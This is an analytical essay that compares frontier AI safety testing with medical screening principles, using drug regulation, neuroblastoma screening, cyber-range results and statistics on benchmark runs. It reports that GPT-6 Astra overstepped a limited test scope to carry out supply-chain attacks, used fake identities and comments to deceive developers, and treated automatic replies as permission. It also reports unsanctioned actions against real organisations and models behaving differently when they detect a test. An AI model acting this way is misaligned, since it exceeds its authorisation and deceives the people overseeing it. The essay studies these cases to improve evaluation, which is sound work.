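In 1937 an American company, S.E. Massengill, began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether the product was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

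*Certified Safe* (2024), which recounts this history, proposes a similar rule for frontier AI. A company could not release a model until a regulator had approved it on the basis of experiments demonstrating its safety. The procedure follows the one that the US Federal Aviation Administration uses for new aircraft designs:

1. A company that plans to use more than a set amount of computing power asks for permission to train the model. It describes the model, the capabilities it expects and its security measures.
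2. During training, the regulator specifies what the model must satisfy before release, and the company plans experiments to show that it meets each requirement.
3. After training, the company carries out the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator sets conditions for its use. It can order a recall later.

Approval differs from screening mainly in how it treats unclear evidence. Doctors presume that a person who comes for screening is well unless the test suggests otherwise. Under approval, a model stays off the market until someone shows that it is safe, so unclear evidence counts against release.

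Approval could also give testers more time. Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration have 6 to 10 months to decide on a new drug, while some AI testers told Axios that they were getting days instead of weeks. Researchers also often have to share one connection to the model, with capped usage.

The idea has had some support within the industry. *Certified Safe* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling the US Senate in 2023 that his company supported risk assessments before deployment as part of licensing. Present practice falls far short of the standards of older high-risk industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies' safety policies on 65 criteria, derived from risk management in fields such as nuclear power and aviation, and gave them low scores. The study called its criteria aspirational, and the scores do not measure how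 dangerous any model is.

A serious weakness of approval is that the regulator would need a complete list of what could go wrong and a reliable experiment for every item on it. *Certified Safe* describes the difficulty of demonstrating safety as perhaps the most troubling challenge for its proposal. If Barnett and Thiergart are right, no such experiments exist for models acting on their own, so the regulator would have to refuse every sufficiently capable model or approve some on inadequate evidence. Moving the burden of proof to the developer means that insufficient evidence counts against approval, but it doesn't provide the missing evidence. Companies might also falsify results or use an unapproved model internally.

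### Where the views part

The disagreements bear on particular principles:

- Whether danger gives warning. Early warning requires a detectable stage before the harm. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that one will reliably occur, and somebody who regards testing as a survey would say that this is what the tests should find out. The principles on the latent stage and natural history turn on this.
- What a clean result permits. For defenders of present testing it can support a release, within limits. The critics would give it little weight, and under approval it would count only if it met a requirement set in advance. This is a dispute about what makes a test suitable.
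- What should follow a positive result. Developers mostly plan to add safeguards and continue, whereas Barnett and Thiergart would have them stop. The principle at issue is the one on accepted treatment.
- Who decides, and where the line goes. Companies now set most of their own thresholds, and an approval scheme would give that job to a regulator. This concerns the policy on whom to treat.
- When to test. Testing just before release misses harm during training and internal use, as well as anything that emerges later. The principle that case-finding should be continuous is relevant here, although it says nothing about how early to begin.

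Testing in 2026 can receive one of three verdicts on each principle. A principle is *met* if there is good evidence that leading developers and testers now follow it. It is *failed* if there is good evidence that they do not, even if they have promised to or are working on it. It is *not yet assessable* if the evidence needed to decide does not exist or is not public, or if the principle has no clear meaning for an AI model.

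Missing evidence does not always lead to the third verdict. The principle on natural history requires adequate understanding, so evidence that nobody has that understanding is enough for a failing verdict. Verdicts may also differ between dangers, because a test that works for cyber capability may reveal little about deception.

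## Whether the danger is important, understood and visible early

Three of the 1968 principles concern the condition being screened for. It should be an important problem, people should understand how it develops, and there should be a stage at which a test can find it before it does harm. Biological weapons, hacking, and models doing things nobody asked them to do differ in how well they meet these principles.

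### Rare but grave

Wilson and Jungner counted phenylketonuria as important despite its rarity. They also wanted planners to consider both the community and the individual. Being overweight might be a mild problem for one person, but they thought its effects on a whole population could justify looking for it.

Supporters of frontier AI testing can similarly argue that a low probability of harm is not in itself a reason against testing. A pandemic started with a model's help may be unlikely in any given year, but it would be bad enough to justify testing for the capability that makes it possible.

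The comparison with phenylketonuria is also weaker because doctors had already seen that disease. They could describe the damage and count the cases, so they knew how rare it was, and anyone who tested enough babies was sure to find some. No one has yet observed an AI-assisted pandemic, and one may never happen. Its low probability is a judgement on which informed people differ widely. If possibility alone were enough, any imagined disaster would qualify if it were large enough. It seems reasonable to require that people have observed at least part of the path to the harm.

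AI-enabled hacking has already caused harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and late that year the UK's Department for Work and Pensions lost some of its online services for days after what Engadget called an AI-powered hack (*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). Both events fell far short of a catastrophe. In biology, we know from history how bad a pandemic can be, but we don't yet know how much a model adds to the abilities of someone who wants to cause one. In Wilson and Jungner's terms, that is a question about the natural history of the condition.

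### From a test result to harm

Unlike a disease, which develops inside one body, a finished AI model doesn't get worse by itself, because its weights stay the same unless somebody retrains it. But everything around the model changes. When the UK AI Security Institute published a test of hacking ability in December 2026, it noted that better supporting software, a bigger budget or human steering could all have improved the results, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The developer's next model is in effect a new patient, usually with more of the dangerous capability than the last one.

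Whether a capability leads to harm also depends on what people do. Someone who wants to misuse a model has to get access to it, get past its safeguards, understand its answers, obtain materials, do the work and avoid discovery. Most tests cover one or two of these steps.

The best public evidence about how well novices can use a model's answers in a laboratory comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Their tasks together modelled reverse genetics, which means making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus in the trial, however, was one that biologists routinely use to carry genes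 into cells. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones.

The study randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

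| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

So few people finished the core tasks that the first difference could easily be due to chance. The second is suggestive but just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The group with models also got further through the procedures, doing better at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked.

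Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that access to models multiplies a novice's chance of succeeding at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The real effect could therefore be anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling.

The same models had done very well on written biology tests, and some had outscored experts. The participants' chat logs suggest why this did not carry over to the participants' work. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that a novice would struggle to notice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

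This trial does not rule out that models help. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. At the success rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. They also left out some of what a real attacker would have to do, such as acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and warned against using their figures as a worst-case estimate.

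The trial also studied models that developers had replaced by the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026. GPT-5 became available to participants only for the last two weeks of the trial, which ended in August 2025, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 announcement from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, was more worrying. It said that models were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been out of reach. The announcement gave no figures for this, so it is hard to tell whether it conflicts with the trial or describes easier tasks.

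### What happened with neuroblastoma

Screening for neuroblastoma, a cancer of infants and young children, shows what can go wrong when a programme starts from a mistaken idea of the disease's natural history. Most of these tumours release substances that laboratories can measure in urine, and about 90% of children diagnosed before the age of 18 months recover. Testing every baby therefore seemed an obvious way to find the tumours while they were still curable.

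Kyoto began screening for neuroblastoma in 1973, and Japan extended the programme to the whole country in the mid-1980s. *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening* (Katanoda, 2016) described how a Kyoto study encouraged paediatricians by reporting that survival had risen from 17.1% to 72.2% after screening began.

Screening can raise the survival rate without saving any lives. Suppose that ten children a year get a deadly form of the disease and two of them survive, a survival rate of 20%. Screening then finds another 15 children whose tumours would have disappeared on their own. The survival rate rises to 68%, or 17 of 25 patients, although the same eight children die.

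Two studies published together in 2002 avoided this problem by counting deaths in whole populations. *Screening of Infants and Mortality Due to Neuroblastoma* (Woods, Gao and colleagues, 2002) covers babies born in Quebec over five years, who were offered tests at three weeks and six months. Doctors there diagnosed 118 cases, where they would normally have expected about 55, yet deaths from neuroblastoma were no lower than in parts of North America without screening.

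*Neuroblastoma screening at one year of age* (Schilling, Spix and colleagues, 2002) compared six German states that offered screening with ten that did not. Screening found neuroblastoma in 149 of the 1,475,773 children tested, and 3 of those 149 died. Another 55 children tested negative but were later diagnosed with the disease, and 14 of them died. The death rate was 1.3 per 100,000 among screened children and 1.2 per 100,000 in the comparison states.

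Schilling and colleagues estimated overdiagnosis at 7 children per 100,000 screened, which implies that around 100 of the 149 tumours would never have caused trouble. Some children died from complications of treatment, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Neuroblastoma Screening (PDQ®)*, a summary for American doctors.

Almost two decades later, Woods (2021), in *Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines*, explained why early detection had not saved lives. Most of the tumours that screening found would have regressed without treatment or responded to mild treatment. The deadly ones often did not release the substances the test measured, or grew too fast for a scheduled test to catch, or resisted treatment even when they were small. Most of the small tumours of infancy were a different disease from the lethal one, not its early stage as the programmes had assumed.

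Japan halted its programme in 2003. One Japanese study did find 72% lower mortality among children who took part than among those who did not, but only a tenth of the children had stayed out, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. Later research found no rise in deaths after the programme ended.

### Overdiagnosis in an AI model

The AI counterpart of overdiagnosis is correctly finding a dangerous capability that nobody would ever have used to cause harm. The test can't show whether the capability would have led to harm. For example, if Hong and colleagues' result holds for later models, a developer that restricts a model because it beats virologists on a written test may be withholding knowledge that novices could not have used anyway. Biologists who could have used it then lose a helpful tool.

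Tests could also miss the most serious dangers, which would be worse than prompting unnecessary precautions. The urine test for neuroblastoma found the slow-growing tumours and missed the fast-growing ones. Written tests of an AI model's knowledge are easy to run, and scores on them have climbed fairly steadily, but the real danger might lie in a capability that appears within one generation of models, or in a model that hides what it can do. Developers could then record many positive results, and add safeguards after each one, without making a catastrophe any less likely.

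Nobody has shown that this is happening, and it would be hard to show. The Canadian and German teams needed millions of unscreened children for comparison, but when a developer finds a dangerous capability and adds safeguards, nobody sees what would have happened without them. The nearest thing to a comparison group may be open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. If testers consider a capability in one of these models dangerous, and nobody does harm with it for years, the finding begins to look like overdiagnosis. This would be a rough comparison, since open-weight models tend to be less capable than the best closed ones, and somebody may still misuse the capability later.

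### Early signs of hacking ability

Models' hacking ability has had a clear latent stage. The UK government reported in December 2025 that models succeeded at under 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and around 50% in 2025, the year a model first completed an expert-level task.

The AI Security Institute then moved from single tasks to cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, is a small, weakly defended company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. Human professionals need about 20 hours to do this, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*, which relayed the institute's figures. By the end of 2026 the institute had a much harder range called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no planted way in.

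| Range | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 22 steps on average; finished 3 of 10 runs |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Finished 6 of 10 runs |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | Finished 2 of 10 runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Finished no runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Finished all 11 runs that went to completion |
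| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Finished all 12 runs |

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the GPT-5.5 result, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts for Zero Energy.

Counting completed steps makes the early stage visible. A pass-or-fail score would have recorded the average Opus 4.6 run as a failure, even though it got halfway through an attack that the next strong model sometimes finished. Similarly, novices with models in the laboratory trial got further through the procedures but did not finish more often. Measuring partial progress may therefore reveal early signs of biological danger too.

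There was less warning before a model solved Zero Energy. The institute spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so on the first attempt. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without any login. Peter Haigh of the British government's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But the same easy conditions applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time, so they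 can't explain the jump between the models.

### Unrequested attacks

We can know that a model is able to attack a network without knowing whether it would do so unasked. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported simulations in which it gave a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra a security test with a limited scope. In 29.2% of runs the model went outside that scope and completed a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

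Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took that as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. After the institute rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit, Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks.

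The rise from 0% to 6.3% to 29.2% may show a condition developing over three models, but there are two reasons for caution. The institute's main reservation was that Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. OpenAI also reached the opposite conclusion from its own tests, in which Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than Sol did. Both results may be correct, because the two organisations used different scenarios and the institute had turned off the classifiers that normally block such attacks. Still, if two competent testers can't agree on which model has the stronger tendency, that tendency is not yet easy to recognise at an early stage.

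### How long the warning lasted

The length of the warning depends on when one starts counting. Scores on simple cyber tasks had been rising since 2023, about three years before the incidents of 2026. But the institute first reported a model finishing a whole simulated intrusion in April 2026, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Counted from that report, the warning lasted about three months at most.

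OpenAI said that the Hugging Face breach did not involve Astra, the first model for which it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level on its scale. It had placed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower. Models below the highest level therefore seem to have been already capable of breaking into a real company.

There was hardly any warning of unrequested attacks, because the harm came before the test. The AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during one of its own cyber evaluations, and GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for 2 of them. When it published the Astra simulations, the institute said that information from earlier incidents was valuable for assessing models. It called spotting failures that no previous model had shown "an urgent and open technical question".

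Delays in publication can use up more of the available time. The institute published the Zero Energy results two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on general sale, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the version on sale had stricter protections. The companies and public bodies that would have to defend themselves still learned of the result after the release.

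### Why detection comes late

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model that helps explain such delays. In their model, an AI system's true level of danger lies on a single scale and rises over time. Each test can detect a certain level of danger, and testers estimate the system's danger as the highest level that any test detects.

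Bova and colleagues assume that a test never gives a positive result for a level above the true one. The estimate is therefore a lower bound, as Barnett and Thiergart said of such tests in general. The AI Security Institute likewise described its Zero Energy results as the least that the models can do.

Now suppose that a developer wants to know when a system crosses a threshold *y\**. The testers notice only if at least one test detects a level between the threshold and the system's true level *y*. Bova and colleagues describe the quality of the tests at each level with a sensitivity rate *r*. If *r* is the same at every level above the threshold, their formula becomes:

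chance of noticing the crossing = 1 − exp(−*r* × (*y* − *y\**))

The table applies this to good tests (*r* = 2) and weak ones (*r* = 0.2). The numbers are purely illustrative.

| How far the system is past the threshold | Good tests | Weak tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 10% |
| 1 | 86% | 18% |
| 3.5 | 99.9% | 50% |

Even good tests have no chance of detecting that a system has crossed the threshold at the moment it does so, which makes some delay unavoidable. Testers have an even chance of noticing once the system is 0.35 units past the threshold if their tests are good, and about 3.5 units past it if their tests are weak. Better tests below the threshold don't shorten this delay, because passing them doesn't show that the system has crossed the threshold.

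In the extreme case, a system passes the hardest test available. Sensitivity above that test's level is zero, so the estimate stays the same while the true level keeps rising. The institute was close to this position after Zero Energy and plans a harder version.

Bova and colleagues concluded that testers should divide their effort between tests near the current best estimate and tests for much more severe danger. The first kind tracks steady progress, and the second limits how far a system can get before anybody notices. They also warned that competition between developers can keep people from building good tests or acting on the results.

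The model is theoretical and relies on simulations rather than being fitted to test results. Nobody knows the value of *r* for any real set of tests, and hacking and biology hardly belong on one scale. The assumption that tests never raise a false alarm is also optimistic. But the main conclusion, that weak tests for severe danger lead to late detection, does not depend on exact numbers.

### Verdicts

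**The first principle, importance, is met.** Developers and government testers concentrate on dangers that would be very serious. Hacking has already caused some harm. The argument for biology rests on the same reasoning as screening for phenylketonuria, but it is weaker because nobody can count the cases. Larger trials with current models would settle most of the remaining doubt. If they showed that models add almost nothing to what people can do without them, biology would no longer rank near the top of the list.

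**Frontier AI testing fails Principle 7, on natural history,** because nobody has an adequate account of how a capability seen in a test leads to harm. The best trial in biology was too small and used models that developers have since replaced, and Zero Energy had no defenders. Schnabel-Besson and colleagues found that screening programmes for rare diseases cannot fully meet this principle in advance either, so the failure is a reason to collect better evidence rather than to stop testing. To change the verdict, researchers would need to repeat the laboratory trial with enough participants for each generation of models, run cyber ranges with a working security team, and follow released models for years to see which capabilities people misuse.

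**Principle 4, a latent stage, is met for hacking ability but cannot yet be assessed for the other dangers.** Testers saw hacking ability grow for about three years before the incidents of 2026, although the clearest warning came only months ahead. In biology, novices' partial progress might be an early sign, but nobody knows what it leads to. For unrequested attacks, testers have a series of rising results, but they obtained it after the first real incidents, and a developer disagrees with them. It would help to settle the matter if testers recorded forecasts of which results will precede which kinds of harm, and by how long, and then checked them. The institute's prediction about Zero Energy was such a forecast, and its failure suggests that even for hacking, testers can recognise the early stage better than they can judge how long it will last.

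## What a positive or a clean test result can prove

Even when a condition has a detectable early stage, a test can miss it. Wilson and Jungner accepted a fairly high rate of false alarms in case-finding but wanted very few missed cases. In 1952, W. G. Smillie, an American critic of mass screening, discussed a set of tests that marks 40 people in every 1,000 as probably ill. He was less concerned about those 40 than about the other 960, who "were told that they were presumably well" (quoted in Schielen). A doctor then examines the 40 and can discover the false alarms, but nobody looks again at the 960. Wilson and Jungner also warned that a screening examination is not "a clean bill of health", and that people should still report symptoms as soon as they occur.

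A model that passes its safety tests is in the position of the 960, except that other people bear the risk of a mistake. Repeated screening also protects less here than in medicine. Schielen cites Thorner and Remein's 1961 monograph for the point that missed cases do less harm if doctors will soon screen the same people again and the disease neither spreads nor progresses quickly. AI developers will test their next model too, but by then the public will already be using any model they wrongly cleared.

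### The same test on safer and more dangerous models

As with the blood test for anaemia, what a result means depends on how common the condition is. The figures below are invented for illustration and assume that testers apply a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity to 1,000 models.

| | 5% are dangerous | 20% are dangerous | 60% are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 40 | 160 | 480 |
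| Dangerous models missed | 10 | 40 | 120 |
| Safe models flagged | 95 | 80 | 40 |
| Safe models cleared | 855 | 720 | 360 |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 30% | 67% | 92% |
| Chance that a cleared model is dangerous | 1.2% | 5.3% | 25% |

The test is equally good in all three columns. If 5% of models are dangerous, most positive results are false alarms and a clean result is nearly always right. If 60% are dangerous, a positive result is nearly always right, but one in four models with a clean result is dangerous.

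Models are becoming more capable, so the share with a dangerous capability is probably rising. A developer whose earlier models all passed and did no harm therefore can't assume that the next clean result is as reliable. The developer also has less reason to dismiss a positive result as a false alarm.

A clean result on this test divides the odds that a model is dangerous by 4.5, whatever they were before. (The 4.5 is the specificity, 0.9, divided by the share of dangerous models that the test misses, 0.2.) A 5% chance of danger (odds of 1 to 19) falls to about 1% (1 to 86), but a 60% chance (3 to 2) falls only to 25% (1 to 3). A second clean result from an equally good test would cut that 25% to about 7%, and a third would cut it to under 2%, but only if the tests' errors are independent. If testers repeat the same test, they will probably miss the same things.

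### Why nobody has the real numbers

Wilson and Jungner required a definitive examination of the whole population, including people who had tested negative, to measure a test's sensitivity and specificity. For bowel cancer, a colonoscopy can usually show whether a person has the disease.

AI testers have no such reference diagnosis. They can confirm that a model is dangerous by getting it to do the dangerous thing, but if it fails, they can only test it more. Waiting doesn't settle the question either. If a model has been on sale for two years and nobody has done harm with it, it may lack the capability, or nobody may have tried.

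Testers also have no settled definition of what they are looking for. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) critiques a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers found that DeepMind's paper did not define severe harm, so they adopted their own definition, which covered single incidents that cost more than $1 billion, kill 100 to 1,000 people, or cause thousands of casualties. Two testers with different definitions could disagree about which models are true cases even if they agreed on what the models had done.

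Dangerous capabilities also come in degrees. Wilson and Jungner pointed out that, strictly speaking, sensitivity and specificity have no meaning for a measurement with no natural gap between the healthy and the ill. If doctors define everyone above a certain level as diseased, nobody above that level can be a false positive. The two figures still matter because most tests measure a disease indirectly and with some error. The same is true of tests on AI models, which mostly measure performance on substitutes for the harmful act.

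Even with a perfect reference diagnosis, there would be too few models to estimate a test's sensitivity precisely. If a test flagged four out of five models known to be dangerous, its estimated sensitivity would be 80%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 28% to over 99%. Five related models also provide less evidence than five unrelated patients. Successive models from one company usually share much of their training data and methods, so whatever hid a capability from the testers in one may hide it in the next.

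The proportion of models that are dangerous is just as uncertain. Anyone interpreting a clean result has to start from a guess about how likely the model was to be dangerous before the test, and reasonable people's guesses may differ widely.

### What a clean run of prompts is worth

Kaur's July 2026 preprint avoids the need for a large population of models by considering how often a single model gives harmful answers. It compares the hypothesis that the model is unsafe and gives harmful answers to a proportion *p_u* of prompts with the hypothesis that the risk is acceptable and the proportion is *p_s*. In the main examples, *p_s* is half of *p_u* because a 50% reduction is the improvement most often claimed in safety reports.

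1. A model with harm rate *p* gets through one prompt without a harmful answer with probability 1 − *p*.
2. It gets through *n* independent prompts with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. This is the chance of a clean run.
3. Dividing the chance of a clean run for the unsafe model by the chance for the acceptable one gives the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio of a clean run = [(1 − *p_u*) / (1 − *p_s*)]^*n*

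4. Multiplying the original odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds.

A ratio of 1 means that the clean run is no evidence at all, and a ratio of 0.5 means that it halves the odds. (The invented test above had a ratio of 0.22.)

Kaur applies the formula to a run of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of requests for harmful material. Suppose the unsafe model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts and the acceptable model once in 2,000. The unsafe model then has a 59% chance of a clean run and the acceptable one a 77% chance. The ratio of the first chance to the second is 0.77, so someone who thought the model 50% likely to be unsafe would still think it about 44% likely after a clean run. If the rates are instead 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, 138 clean prompts halve the odds that the model is unsafe, and 520 cut them almost fourteenfold.

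| Harm rate of the unsafe model | Chance that it passes 520 prompts | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, and Kaur's working limit for a feasible benchmark is 100,000. Even a clean result on the 2,100-prompt set would not halve the odds that a model causes harm at a rate of 1 in 100,000.

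Clean runs would be stronger evidence if the model were compared with one that never gives a harmful answer, rather than one that is half as harmful, but the difference is smaller than one might expect. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, halving the odds would still take 693 prompts instead of 1,386.

How much evidence is enough depends on how bad each mistake would be. Kaur imagines a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Starting from even odds that the model is unsafe, the regulator needs to reduce those odds a hundredfold, which takes 9,204 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. By the same formula, the regulator would need about 3,300 prompts if 5% of models were unsafe, and about 10,000 if 60% were.

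A clean run supports a limited claim. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, a tester can be 95% confident that the harm rate on prompts of that kind is below about 1 in 174. This is useful to know, but a million such prompts from users could still produce more than 5,000 harmful answers.

### Better tests instead of longer ones

The calculation so far assumes a fixed list of prompts, but skilled testers adjust each attempt based on how the model responded to the last one. Kaur treats a whole campaign of such attempts as one trial. The campaign's sensitivity is how often it would succeed against an unsafe model, and its false alarm rate is how often it would succeed against an acceptable one.

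Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. A fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 clean prompts to lower the odds by the same factor at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose that the campaign still succeeds against 90% of unsafe models, but also against 85% of acceptable ones. Five failed campaigns would together reduce the odds that a model is unsafe less than one failure of the better campaign would. If the campaign succeeded equally often against both kinds of model, failure would provide no evidence. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of real campaigns.

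A test with a high success rate can therefore be a poor one. If scorers count any answer that contains textbook virology as dangerous, nearly every capable model will fail, including models that could not help anyone build a weapon. Lengthening the test would not fix this, but more discriminating scoring would.

To measure how well a campaign works, testers need a positive control, which is a model known to have the capability. If the campaign fails to bring out the capability in that model, its failure to do so in another model is little evidence that the capability is absent. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish how often their procedures succeed in bringing out the capability. AI testing lacks sensitivity figures, and these rates would be the closest substitute.

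A positive control is only a partial substitute for a reference diagnosis. A capability that developers deliberately trained into a model may be easier to bring out than one that arose unplanned, and a model may behave differently if it recognises the test. The false alarm rate is even harder to measure, because measuring it requires a model known to be acceptable.

### When prompts are not independent

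The formula treats every prompt as an independent trial, but benchmark writers often produce many variations on a few templates. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others, so the tenth version adds much less information than the first.

Kaur borrows a standard correction from survey sampling. With families of *m* related prompts and a correlation of *ρ* between answers in the same family, the effective number of prompts is roughly:

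effective number = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*]

If prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 within each family, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, that is just enough to halve the odds and far too few to cut them tenfold. The real correlations are mostly unknown, so this example shows how large the error could be and is not an estimate for AdvBench.

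Testers can also make this mistake by counting an expert's 100 messages to a model as 100 trials when each message was based on the last reply. The whole conversation is one trial. For Claude 2, released in 2023, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. But it had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers could estimate how many prompts were risky but not how often a user would receive a harmful answer.

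In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result reported with both an exact count of harmful answers and an exact number of trials. The most recent of those documents dates from May 2025, so newer ones may be more complete.

The worst case is a model that selects how to behave as soon as it detects signs of a test. All its answers then follow from that one selection, and thousands of further prompts may provide almost no new evidence.

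Besides assuming independence, the formula applies only to prompts like those in the test. The prompts in AdvBench and a similar benchmark were quite unlike 9,089 real questions from chatbot users. Kaur cautions that this comparison covers ordinary users, not attackers, whose requests may resemble the benchmarks more closely.

All of this comes from a single preprint by a security company's research group. Its harm rates are assumptions, and Kaur concedes that published estimates for frontier models are sparse. The mathematics is more reliable, because it is elementary and its central result dates from 1983. Even if the assumed rates were far off, a few hundred prompts still could not rule out very rare harms.

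### One success against many failures

A clean test result can be good evidence that a model seldom does something harmful, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can't do it.

One success is nearly enough to show that a model can do something at all. Kaur puts the likelihood ratio for a reproduced success at 1 divided by the procedure's false-positive rate. If the procedure would wrongly report a success for 1 in 100 models that lack the capability, a success multiplies by 100 the odds that the model has it. A clean run barely changes those odds when a capable model succeeds only rarely, because such a model would probably have produced a clean run too.

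Barnett and Thiergart thought that tests set only a lower bound on a model's abilities. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, a single completed run of Zero Energy would have been enough to show that GPT-6 Astra can take over a network like the one in that test, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol's failures leave its limits unknown. Testers still have to check each success, because a scoring error or a leaked answer can produce a false one.

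When a test measures how often a model does harm, one harmful answer may be only weak evidence that the model is unsafe. If an unsafe model gives harmful answers at a rate of 1 in 100, it would be expected to give about five in 520 prompts, and the acceptable model between two and three. A single harmful answer is then evidence that the model is acceptable. Kaur calculates that for 520 prompts, a clean run is stronger evidence than one harmful answer when the unsafe model's rate is above about 1 in 750, and weaker evidence below that. This comparison doesn't help if a single harmful answer could be catastrophic.

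DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows what it takes to argue that a capability is absent. DeepMind argued first that a model can cause severe harm covertly only if it has both the stealth of a top human expert and an awareness of its own situation, and second that its tests showed Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. The second claim relies on clean test results, but no test of the model can establish the first, which connects those results to the harm.

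*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* challenges that connection with two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Both accidents required only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks. They show that a single harmful change can get past human oversight without expert stealth. They don't show that a clumsy model could sabotage a company on purpose, and Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm.

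Two of the reviewers also tried to weigh DeepMind's evidence much as Kaur recommends, by asking whether each set of results was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They found the exercise valuable as a discipline, but its outputs were not directly useful because the likelihoods were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. Benchmarks at least come with a count of trials, which many arguments in a safety case lack.

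### Which view the statistics support

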